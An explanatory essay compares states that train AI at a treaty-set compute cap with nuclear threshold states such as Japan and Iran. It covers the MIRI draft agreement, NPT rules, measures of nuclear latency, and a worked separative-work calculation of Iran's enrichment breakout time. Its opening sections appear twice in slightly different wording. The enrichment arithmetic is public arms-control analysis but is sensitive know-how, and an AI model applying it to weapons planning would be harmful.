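# Could states at a training-compute cap break out? The comparison with nuclear latency

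## Why states at a training-compute cap are compared with nuclear threshold states

A cap on training compute limits how much calculation anyone may use to build a single AI model. Several groups of researchers want states to agree on such a cap by treaty, to slow or stop the development of AI systems that they consider too dangerous to build. The treaty would not necessarily take away a state's chips, engineers or know-how, so a state that trains models at the permitted maximum might be able to exceed it soon after deciding to. Japan is in a similar position with nuclear weapons. It has no bomb, but it has the industry to make the material for one. Arms-control specialists call such a country a threshold state, meaning one that could cross a forbidden line soon after deciding to. Breakout means crossing that line, openly or secretly, after a period of compliance.

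### What a cap would limit

Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. A treaty could limit either quantity. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which limit total operations, from hardware caps, which limit the computing capacity an actor may own and use. For example, a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five Nvidia H100 chips. The comparison with nuclear weapons mostly concerns FLOP caps, so "compute cap" here means an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any single model.

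The people who propose training-compute caps would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Developers can estimate the compute in advance, and inspectors can check it. Training a leading model also leaves physical traces, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the supply of those chips depends on a few companies: ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory.

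A limit has to apply to training, before the model exists, because a finished model is hard to control. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. The trained model is a file, and for the top openly released models it is around one terabyte, which anyone can copy. A state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to its rivals.

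Training compute is a proxy with a well-known weakness, which is that better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. In the estimates Barnett collects, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A cap may not stop this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* used a catalogue of past innovations to estimate how many could have been developed under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even at the bottom of Barnett's range, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one of nearly 10^25 FLOP today, so a state could keep gaining ability while staying at the cap.

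### Where to set it

There are several ways to draw the line, and they differ in how many states they put close to it. *AI breakout time*, an essay written shortly before the US-Chinese summit of September 2026, lists the main ones.

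## Why states at a training-compute cap are compared with nuclear threshold states

A cap on training compute limits how much calculation anyone may use to build a single AI model. Several groups of researchers want states to agree on such a cap by treaty, to slow or stop the development of AI systems that they consider too dangerous to build. The treaty would not necessarily take away a state's chips, engineers or know-how, so a state that trains models at the permitted maximum might be able to exceed it at short notice. Arms-control specialists use the term "threshold state" for a country that could cross a forbidden line soon after deciding to, such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the industry to make the material for one. Breakout means crossing that line, openly or secretly, after a period of compliance.

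### What a cap would limit

During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. A treaty could limit either quantity. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which limit total operations, from hardware caps, which limit the computing capacity an actor may own and use. A hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five of Nvidia's H100 chips. The comparison with nuclear weapons mostly concerns an agreed FLOP cap on the training of any single model.

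Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors, who drafted a treaty that caps training compute, would rather limit what a model can do. But no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, as they explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Developers can estimate its training compute in advance, and inspectors can check it. Large-scale training also leaves physical traces, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The supply of those chips depends on a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory.

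A limit has to apply to training rather than use, so that it takes effect before the model exists. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The trained model is a file, around one terabyte for the top openly released models, which is easy to copy. A state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way to prove it to its rivals.

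Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, though, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* took a catalogue of past innovations, estimated how many of them researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even at the bottom of Barnett's range, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would in two years match what takes nearly 10^25 today, so a state that stays at the cap may still be able to train more capable models.

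### Where to set it

Governments could set the limit in several ways, which differ in how many states end up close to it. *AI breakout time*, an essay written shortly before the US-Chinese summit of September 2026, lists the main ones. Governments could freeze each company at its current level. That keeps the number of developers at the frontier small, but it requires everyone behind the leader to accept staying behind, which is a lot to ask of a rival power. They could instead let laggards rise to the leader's level and go no further. Or they could set the same fixed cap for everybody, which also lets anyone still below it catch up. A state or firm that reaches the cap after the leaders through this permitted catch-up is a late entrant.

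The essay itself favours a different method, which starts from the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one and sets the cap low enough to keep that time long. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a newer kind of limit, which leaves model size unrestricted but limits the share of a company's compute that goes into research on making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. The company would keep its chips and could presumably switch them back to that research, so the problem of breakout remains.

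### The MIRI draft agreement

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues shows what a fixed cap might look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a likely cause of human extinction. MIRI published the draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and the rules on training depend on scale:

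| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is further training of an existing model, and the draft applies the term to any training of a model that predates the treaty. It sets a separate limit on post-training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are public and nobody can withdraw them, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications to them.

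That cap is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Other proposals are more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with strict limits, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under MIRI's cap, the leading states would have exceeded the limit before signing, so their ability to do so would not be in doubt, but how fast they could do it again would be.

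The chip rules are meant to keep them from doing so. Within 120 days, each member would have to gather every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from factory to data centre and check what the chips are doing. They could also restrict the connections between chips, so that a cluster can run existing models but cannot easily train new ones. The coalition could limit annual chip production, expressly to prevent a build-up that would make breakout faster.

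The figure of 16 comes from a calculation that, at realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 in roughly three hours. A dangerous system might take far more compute than the legal limit, but large data centres could pass that limit almost at once, and supervision is what prevents them. Scher and colleagues concede this. They write that destroying the chips and the plants that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they judge that monitoring can work and that existing AI services are worth keeping.

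No compute cap of this kind is in force. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable US-Chinese limit might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The two governments have since taken two diplomatic steps, neither of which limits training. They agreed later that month to hold talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

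### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The nuclear side of the comparison is based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It divides them into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five may have nuclear weapons for the time being, but they must negotiate towards disarmament and must not pass the weapons on. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

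The treaty is much less clear about what the other members may do short of building a bomb. Article IV affirms a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but it does not mention enrichment, which raises the share of fissile uranium in the material, or reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes have civilian uses, but they also yield fissile material, the hardest ingredient of a bomb to obtain. Governments have argued for decades over whether Article IV includes a right to enrich and reprocess. The treaty bans neither, and a member may run enrichment and reprocessing plants under inspection. A member can therefore come quite close to a weapon while complying with the treaty.

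A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can also withdraw under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The MIRI draft has the same condition but requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require a departing state to do the same with its enrichment plants. A state determined to leave might not hand over its data centres, and Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea as a warning that penalties may not be enough.

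### The argument

If a compute cap lets everyone rise to the same level, it may do for AI roughly what Article IV has done for nuclear industry. The case for worrying about this has four premises:

1. A state at the cap could exceed it quickly.
2. Other states know this and act on it.
3. If the cap falters, each has reason to move first.
4. More states at the cap make such a collapse likelier, or worse when it comes.

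The nuclear case suggests that letting states catch up to the cap would give more of them the capacity to break out. A rule that allows catch-up would then make the treaty fairer to states that are behind, and probably easier for them to sign, but also more dangerous if it fails. AI researchers have made parts of this argument, mostly while discussing other questions.

Nuclear research offers the concept of breakout time and a way to estimate it, but it can't show how fast an AI breakout would be. *AI breakout time* predicts that the last stretch will be the fastest, because each generation of models helps researchers build the next, so a higher cap leaves less time. Enriched uranium, by contrast, doesn't help anyone design better centrifuges. How long an actor would need to reach a given AI capability depends on chips, algorithms and staff, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett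 and Scher, 2025) lists this among the questions still to be researched.

The nuclear record is most useful for understanding how rivals behave. For decades states have watched neighbours approach the bomb and have bargained with them, threatened them and occasionally bombed their facilities. AI strategists already draw on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of such comparisons, includes the idea that mutual vulnerability to attacks on AI infrastructure could deter either side from seeking dominance. Barnett and Scher suspect that such an arrangement stays stable only while each side can observe the other's projects. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country withdraws to race for superintelligence, this could lead others to follow. Barnett adds that states which expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. There has never been a compute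 cap, so none of this is evidence about how states would behave under one.

The effect of the number of threshold states is harder to judge. There have been few nuclear threshold states, so researchers have only a small sample. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, more actors become able to commit one and enforcement gets more expensive. This does not show that a larger group is more likely to end in a rush or a war. There is some reason to expect a larger group, however. Most countries can do without an enrichment plant, but AI is a general-purpose technology with commercial uses nearly everywhere, so many governments would want to be at the cap even if they did not intend to exceed it.

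States also do not hold all of this capacity themselves. Governments own or closely control most enrichment and reprocessing, but companies own much of the world's AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. The MIRI draft would let large data centres remain privately owned and make each government responsible for the firms under its jurisdiction. A state could therefore be at the cap because its firms train at the maximum, even if its government trains nothing. Breakout could begin when a ministry takes over a company's data centre or when a company hides a training run from its own government, and there is little nuclear precedent for the second.

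Firms may also have an incentive to move first. The economists Fudenberg and Koh point to an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh think this suggests that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. If so, a credible report that one firm had ended its pause would remove the others' reason to hold back.

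## Nuclear latency, hedging and breakout time, with Japan as the example

Several terms for a country that could build a nuclear weapon but hasn't differ in meaning, though writers on nuclear weapons often treat them as synonyms. Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Hedging is deliberately keeping or improving that ability while putting off the decision to build. A state with threshold status is a short time away from having a weapon, and breakout time is the time from the decision to build until the state has one.

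Definitions of latency vary. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (2014) defines it as the possession of many or all of the technologies, materials, skills and resources that a weapon requires, which most industrial countries have to some degree. Whitlark and Mehta's *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) defines it only by whether a state operates an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Analysts agree even less about the threshold. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) finds no common view of which activities would show that a state had reached it. Enriching uranium beyond 20% is one candidate, because it has few peaceful uses.

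### Why the terms need to be kept apart

A state with only reactors has some latency but is not near the threshold. In 1977, Norway and Mexico had reactors, but their only plutonium was inside the fuel, and neither had a reprocessing plant to extract it. That year, a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated in *Swords from Plowshares* that such a state would need four years to build a bomb, most of that time to build the reprocessing plant. The political scientist Scott Sagan reviews this and other estimates in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010).

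The Netherlands has a large enrichment plant owned by Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners and sells reactor fuel. The country is much closer to a bomb than Norway was, but the fuel business is enough to explain the plant. More countries may build plants for similar reasons. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that countries are considering their own plants as a "hedge" against supply shocks, which differs from hedging in the nuclear-weapons sense.

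Unlike the Netherlands, Yugoslavia hedged openly but had little nuclear capacity. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, one of its senior commanders, announced that the country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that the choice depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". At the time it had a few research reactors and a small reprocessing facility near Belgrade, which could separate plutonium only in laboratory amounts.

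So one can infer little about an owner's intentions from the size of its plant, or about how close a government is to a weapon from its threats. The same problem would arise under a compute cap, because a state that trains at the permitted maximum to sell AI services may have the same data centres as one that does so to keep the option of exceeding the cap.

### Schelling's schedule

In a 1976 article, *Who Will Have the Bomb?*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the question of who "has the bomb" was badly put. India had exploded a nuclear device two years earlier. Schelling argued that people who said India had the bomb meant that it had the experts, laboratories and equipment to produce one if it decided to. They did not mean that it had a weapon in storage, and perhaps did not care whether it did. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said didn't really have an army but could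 have one a day after deciding to.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, returned to the point and proposed a replacement. The answer should be a schedule of how many weapons, and of what yield, a government could mobilise by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, having already produced weapons, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. (Schelling wanted the schedule in order to ask whether a disarmed world would be stable, which is a question for later.)

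A schedule gives more information than a single breakout time. Two countries might both need a year to build a first bomb, but one could then add a bomb every month while the other would have used up its material. A rival would want to know which it faced when judging the threat. The idea also applies fairly easily to AI, where the schedule would list how many training operations a state could perform by each date. One entry would be the earlier calculation that 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in roughly three hours.

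The schedule is hard to fill in. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera", because countries that start from the same technology will take different lengths of time to build a weapon. He points out that Saddam Hussein's badly run and corrupt programme was much closer to a weapon in 1991 than the CIA had estimated, while Libya's made almost no progress.

### How researchers measure latency

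Poor measures have made latency look much more common than it is. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons if they had the fissile material. Sagan shows that others soon dropped the condition about fissile material. Greenpeace, for example, reported that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months.

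Academic work made a similar mistake. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study scored countries on ten indicators, such as steel output, nitric acid production and chemical engineers. Meyer had no direct measure of bomb-making skill, so he used whether a country had run a research reactor for three years and whether it made cars, or assembled them and made radios or televisions. He found 34 latent states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the study and found 48 in 1992, partly because he assumed that anyone could buy uranium. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke later built an index that dropped some of the indicators, but they still did not require a source of fissile material. Their index placed Trinidad and Tobago closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later.

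Sagan argues that these studies confuse latency with self-sufficiency. They assess whether a country could eventually support a weapons programme without outside help, which no country has ever done. Even the United States and the Soviet Union relied on foreign scientists, and the Soviets also used spies. Latency is how quickly a state could get a weapon from its current position, which depends mostly on fissile material.

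The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann therefore counts the plants that produce fissile material. His book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) describes a database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, from laboratory to commercial scale, which he built over many years with research assistants and nuclear engineers. The opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, gives two main reasons for leaving out reactors.

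Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the slow part of getting fissile material. States have taken an average of about six years to show that they could enrich or reprocess, and ten to produce significant quantities. Of the 18 countries that tried to develop enrichment centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and they needed an average of fifteen years to get to a large plant. Reactors are also too common to distinguish countries by their latency. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), which presented the first version of the data, lists 69 countries that had built a research reactor, more than half of which had never pursued enrichment or reprocessing.

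His other reason is that rivals notice such plants. In the early 1980s Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material, while Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. Fuhrmann thinks Belgium might well have built a bomb first if both countries had tried. Yet other governments worried about Argentina, and he finds no sign that anyone was thinking about a Belgian bomb.

This example supports Fuhrmann's choice if the aim is to explain how other states behave, but it is a problem if the aim is to measure how close a state is to a weapon. Belgium was near the threshold and would not show up in a count of working plants. Fuhrmann accepts that a highly industrialised state without a plant could perhaps build a weapon in under a year if it made this its top priority. The database is better read as a record of visible latency than as a ranking of breakout times.

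The total of 33 counts every country that has had such a plant at any time since the 1940s, including those that went on to build weapons and those that later gave up their plants, so it doesn't mean that 33 countries are close to a bomb today. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, thirteen countries reached only partial latency (gram quantities in a laboratory), ten could produce enough material for at least one bomb, and ten built nuclear weapons. In the 2015 version, the number of countries with working plants peaked at 22 in 1987, including the nuclear-armed states.

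### Who hedges, and why

In the 1960s many officials expected dozens of states to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite tries to explain why this did not happen, and gives the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back. Part of his explanation is that many governments neither pursued the bomb nor gave it up. He calls this nuclear hedging and treats it as a distinct national strategy between pursuit and rollback. Hedging need not be permanent, and he warns that some of these states may resume weapons development.

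Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) divides hedgers into three kinds. As Shaw (2022) describes it in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Narang first considers whether the state faces a serious security threat. If it doesn't, he expects technical hedging, in which the state develops the relevant technology and leaves the option of a bomb implicit. If it does but has a formal guarantee from a great power, he expects insurance hedging, in which the state shortens its time to a bomb in case the guarantee fails. He expects a threatened state with no guarantor and no domestic consensus for the bomb to become a hard hedger, ready to go ahead once that consensus forms. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Narang's examples: Argentina and Brazil as technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

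The scheme is useful for predicting what would make each kind of state change its mind. An ally's wavering should matter much more to an insurance hedger than to a technical one. The scheme also avoids the measurement problem, because Narang studies how states seek weapons rather than how long they would take to get them.

Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored the possibility of nuclear weapons, so Narang's theory cannot explain countries that invested heavily in nuclear technology without ever considering a bomb. The term "hedging" may also imply a plan that a government doesn't have. Sagan uses Itty Abraham's idea of nuclear *ambivalence* for cases where leaders are undecided or ministries want different things. From outside, a divided government with an enrichment plant may look much like one that is deliberately waiting.

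### Japan

Japan is the standard example of a threshold state because it already has the material for a bomb. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of that was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract, and about 9 tonnes was in Japan. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, so the domestic stock alone would be enough for roughly a thousand bombs.

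Japan officially holds the plutonium to fuel reactors. It has few energy resources and has long planned to recycle its spent fuel, but its reactors have used plutonium much more slowly than planners expected, especially since the Fukushima accident of 2011. In 2018 the government promised to reduce the stock, then about 47 tonnes, and not to let it grow beyond that level. A large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, under construction since 1993, could separate several more tonnes a year. In August 2024 its owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. Japan's older plant at Tokai stopped reprocessing in the 2000s. How quickly Japan could build a bomb has therefore depended for years on plutonium separated earlier and on the people who know how to separate more.

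Japan lacks a weapon. *Swords from Plowshares* listed the steps that remain for a state with fissile material: converting it to metal, designing the device, fabricating the device and its components, and preparing and conducting a test. Japan has no known warhead design and no test site, and its plutonium comes from power reactors, which makes a weapon harder to design but not impossible. It builds excellent space rockets, but a nuclear missile also needs a compact warhead and a vehicle that protects it on re-entry.

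Estimates of how long this would take differ by more than a factor of four. In 1977, Wohlstetter's team thought Japan could have a bomb within one year if it worked on the steps in parallel. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also said within a year in 1999. Fuhrmann cites analysts who consider two years more reasonable and others who say less than six months. In War on the Rocks, he writes that any state that can enrich or reprocess would need perhaps a few months. The International Panel on Fissile Materials has said that states with separated plutonium could make weapons within weeks. Some of the variation comes from different endpoints, since a crude device takes less time than a tested warhead on a missile. The two one-year estimates were made 22 years apart, which suggests that the amount of plutonium does not determine the timeline.

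To build a nuclear weapon, Japan would have to design and make the components and take plutonium out of facilities that the IAEA inspects, so other governments would probably find out well before it had one. Journalists often write that Japan is "a screwdriver's turn away" from the bomb, which Fuhrmann calls a bit of an exaggeration. It seems to be a larger exaggeration than that, because the phrase describes a state that already has finished components.

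Political restraints are at least as important as the technical ones. A 1955 law limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, and Japan belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since 1967, governments have also said they follow the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them onto its territory. Parliament adopted the principles in a 1971 resolution but never made them law. Strong public aversion to nuclear weapons, which goes back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, underlies the principles.

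The American alliance also discourages Japan from building a bomb, but only as long as Japan trusts it. Narang reads Japan as an insurance hedger whose leaders hint at a bomb whenever their surroundings become more dangerous, which prompts Washington to reaffirm its nuclear umbrella. Officials' statements offer some direct evidence for this. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, has called the civilian nuclear programme a latent deterrent, and an unnamed defence official quoted by Fuhrmann thought that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin". These statements show that some officials value the option, but not that such hints deter anyone or that Japan built its fuel cycle to have that option. Narang himself allows that Japan might lack the domestic consensus to act on the threat.

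The principles came under new pressure in late 2025. In November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to assure parliament that they would survive a planned revision of the national security strategy. She had earlier questioned the third principle, arguing that keeping American weapons out of Japan might weaken American protection. In December an official in the prime minister's office told reporters, off the record, that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons, and the government responded by restating the principles. Letting American weapons in would not change Japan's breakout time, and might even reduce its interest in a bomb. The official, however, was advocating the decision to build one, which is the point from which breakout time is measured.

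### Computing a breakout time

Part of the breakout time for uranium follows from physics. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90%, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Centrifuges enrich uranium by repeatedly separating it into a part with more uranium-235 and a part with less.

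Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They start from a value function, where x is the share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either extreme, so sorting uranium into a rich part and a poor part raises the total value. The separative work is the increase. For a quantity P of product, T of waste (called tails) and F of feed, all in kilograms:

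Separative work = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

The quantities must also balance, both in total mass (F = P + T) and in uranium-235 (F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T).

Suppose a state wants uranium enriched to 90%, starts from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves tails of 0.3%. The balance equations give 218.2 kilograms of feed and 217.2 of tails for each kilogram of product. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is about 193 units per kilogram of product. The IAEA's rule of thumb for a first bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90%. Producing that much takes about 5,360 units.

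The 2015 nuclear deal limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, the starting material for further enrichment. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. For fifteen years, it could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to no more than 3.67%. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.

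An IR-1 performs somewhere between 0.7 and 1 unit a year. At 0.9, the permitted machines supply about 4,550 units a year, which gives these times for one bomb's worth of 90% uranium:

| Starting material | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 | 14 months |
| The permitted 300 kg, then natural uranium | 4,415 | Just under 12 months |
| As much 3.67% uranium as needed | 1,460 | Just under 4 months |
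| Uranium at 60% | 62 | 5 days |

The second row shows the terms of the deal, which explain the one-year breakout time that American officials advertised. That figure is slightly uncertain because it depends on the output of each machine. Breakout would take fifteen months at 0.7 units per machine and about ten and a half months at 1.0.

The rows show why the deal needed both limits. The permitted stock saves only about two months, because it contains less than a third of the uranium-235 in a bomb. A stock about four times as large would have been enough for a bomb, and would have cut the time to under four months with the same machines. (The third row assumes that enrichment stops when the tails are down to the level of natural uranium.) As a rough check, the same arithmetic gives just under two months for Iran before the deal, when it had about 10,000 centrifuges running and plenty of low-enriched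 uranium. American officials were then saying two to three months.

The figure in the last row is surprisingly small because most of the work in enrichment comes at the beginning, when there is the most material to process. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium starts as 218 kilograms of natural uranium. By the time the material reaches 3.67%, only about 30 kilograms are left and 73% of the separative work is done. Starting from 60%, with tails of 20%, less than 2 kilograms of feed yield a kilogram of product. A stock at 60% has therefore already had nearly all the enrichment work needed for a bomb, even though it may seem to be only two-thirds of the way there.

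Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal. Just before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium, enough for nine bombs on these assumptions. Five days is a minimum, since operators would need time to rearrange the centrifuges and fill them with gas. But 62 units of work doesn't require a big plant. About 170 newer centrifuges, at five units a year each, could do it in under four weeks.

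### What the figure leaves out

The one-year breakout time in the Iran deal is the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and building the bomb would take longer. By the same measure, Japan's breakout time would be close to zero because its plutonium is already separated, but estimates of the time it would need to build a weapon usually range from several months to two years. Breakout times are therefore comparable only when they use the same endpoint.

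Estimates for the rest of the work are much less certain than the enrichment arithmetic. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues divided the making of a first uranium weapon into 196 tasks. They estimated that a crash programme would take 260 weeks starting from uranium ore concentrate, or 216 weeks, about four years, if the state already had a prototype enrichment plant. Sagan thinks this could be far too long. The schedule follows American Cold War standards of safety and reliability, with 24 weeks to verify the speed of a gun mechanism and 40 to finalise the design. A government in a hurry could skip much of that or use a design bought on the black market. He also notes that the model assumes more competence than many programmes have had, which biases its estimates downwards. Iraq launched a crash effort in August 1990, hoping for a bomb by the following April, but had not produced one when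 it lost the war in February.

Delivery adds more time if the state wants a warhead on a missile, but perhaps very little if a crude device carried by aircraft or ship is enough.

Secret sites are a more serious omission, because they could make the real time much shorter. The calculation assumes overt breakout, in which a state uses the plants that inspectors know about. The Washington Institute also counts it as overt breakout when a state leaves the treaty before making a bomb, as North Korea did. Narang expects most future proliferators to hide their programmes instead. A government could design the weapon in advance, in buildings that contain no nuclear material, or move a stock of 60% uranium to a small hidden plant. Inspectors might then learn of the decision only after much of the breakout time had passed.

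## How quickly a state at the compute cap could exceed it

Analysts estimated Iran's breakout time by dividing the enrichment work that remained by the work its centrifuges could do in a year. The same division works for training compute, with operations in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges. A state with a large stock of chips could complete a run just over the cap in a few hours, and one a thousand times larger in about four months. It is much harder to say what the state would have once the run finished.

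### What a state at the cap holds

Training a model takes chips, data centres with enough power, data, algorithms (the design of the model and the methods for training it) and staff who can make all of this work together. A cap on the size of each run doesn't directly limit any of these. It limits only the product, which is the file of trained parameters, or weights. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore adds other controls:

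| What the state holds | Does a cap per run limit it? | What the MIRI draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | Tracking, and possibly a limit on annual production |
| Data centres and power | No | Inspection, and possibly slower connections between chips |
| Data | No | Inspectors may examine the data for runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| Algorithms | No | A ban on research towards more capable general models |
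| Staff | No | Interviews, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Weights of new models | Yes | Monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| Weights of older models | No | A limit on post-training |

Some of these assets last longer than others. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so a limit on chip production would gradually reduce what a state could do in a breakout. Separated plutonium and skills last far longer. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands of people, or perhaps tens of thousands, can do the research their draft would ban. A ban could stop those people from learning more, but they would keep the knowledge they already have.

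Chips matter most for speed, and a cap per run doesn't limit how many a state can collect. If inspectors approved every run, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could train about 3,100 models of 10^24 FLOP in a year, one after another, without breaking the rule. Together these runs would use more than 3×10^27 FLOP, and the cap only forbids putting it all into one model. The same chips run AI services for customers, so their owners have a commercial reason to buy more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ends.

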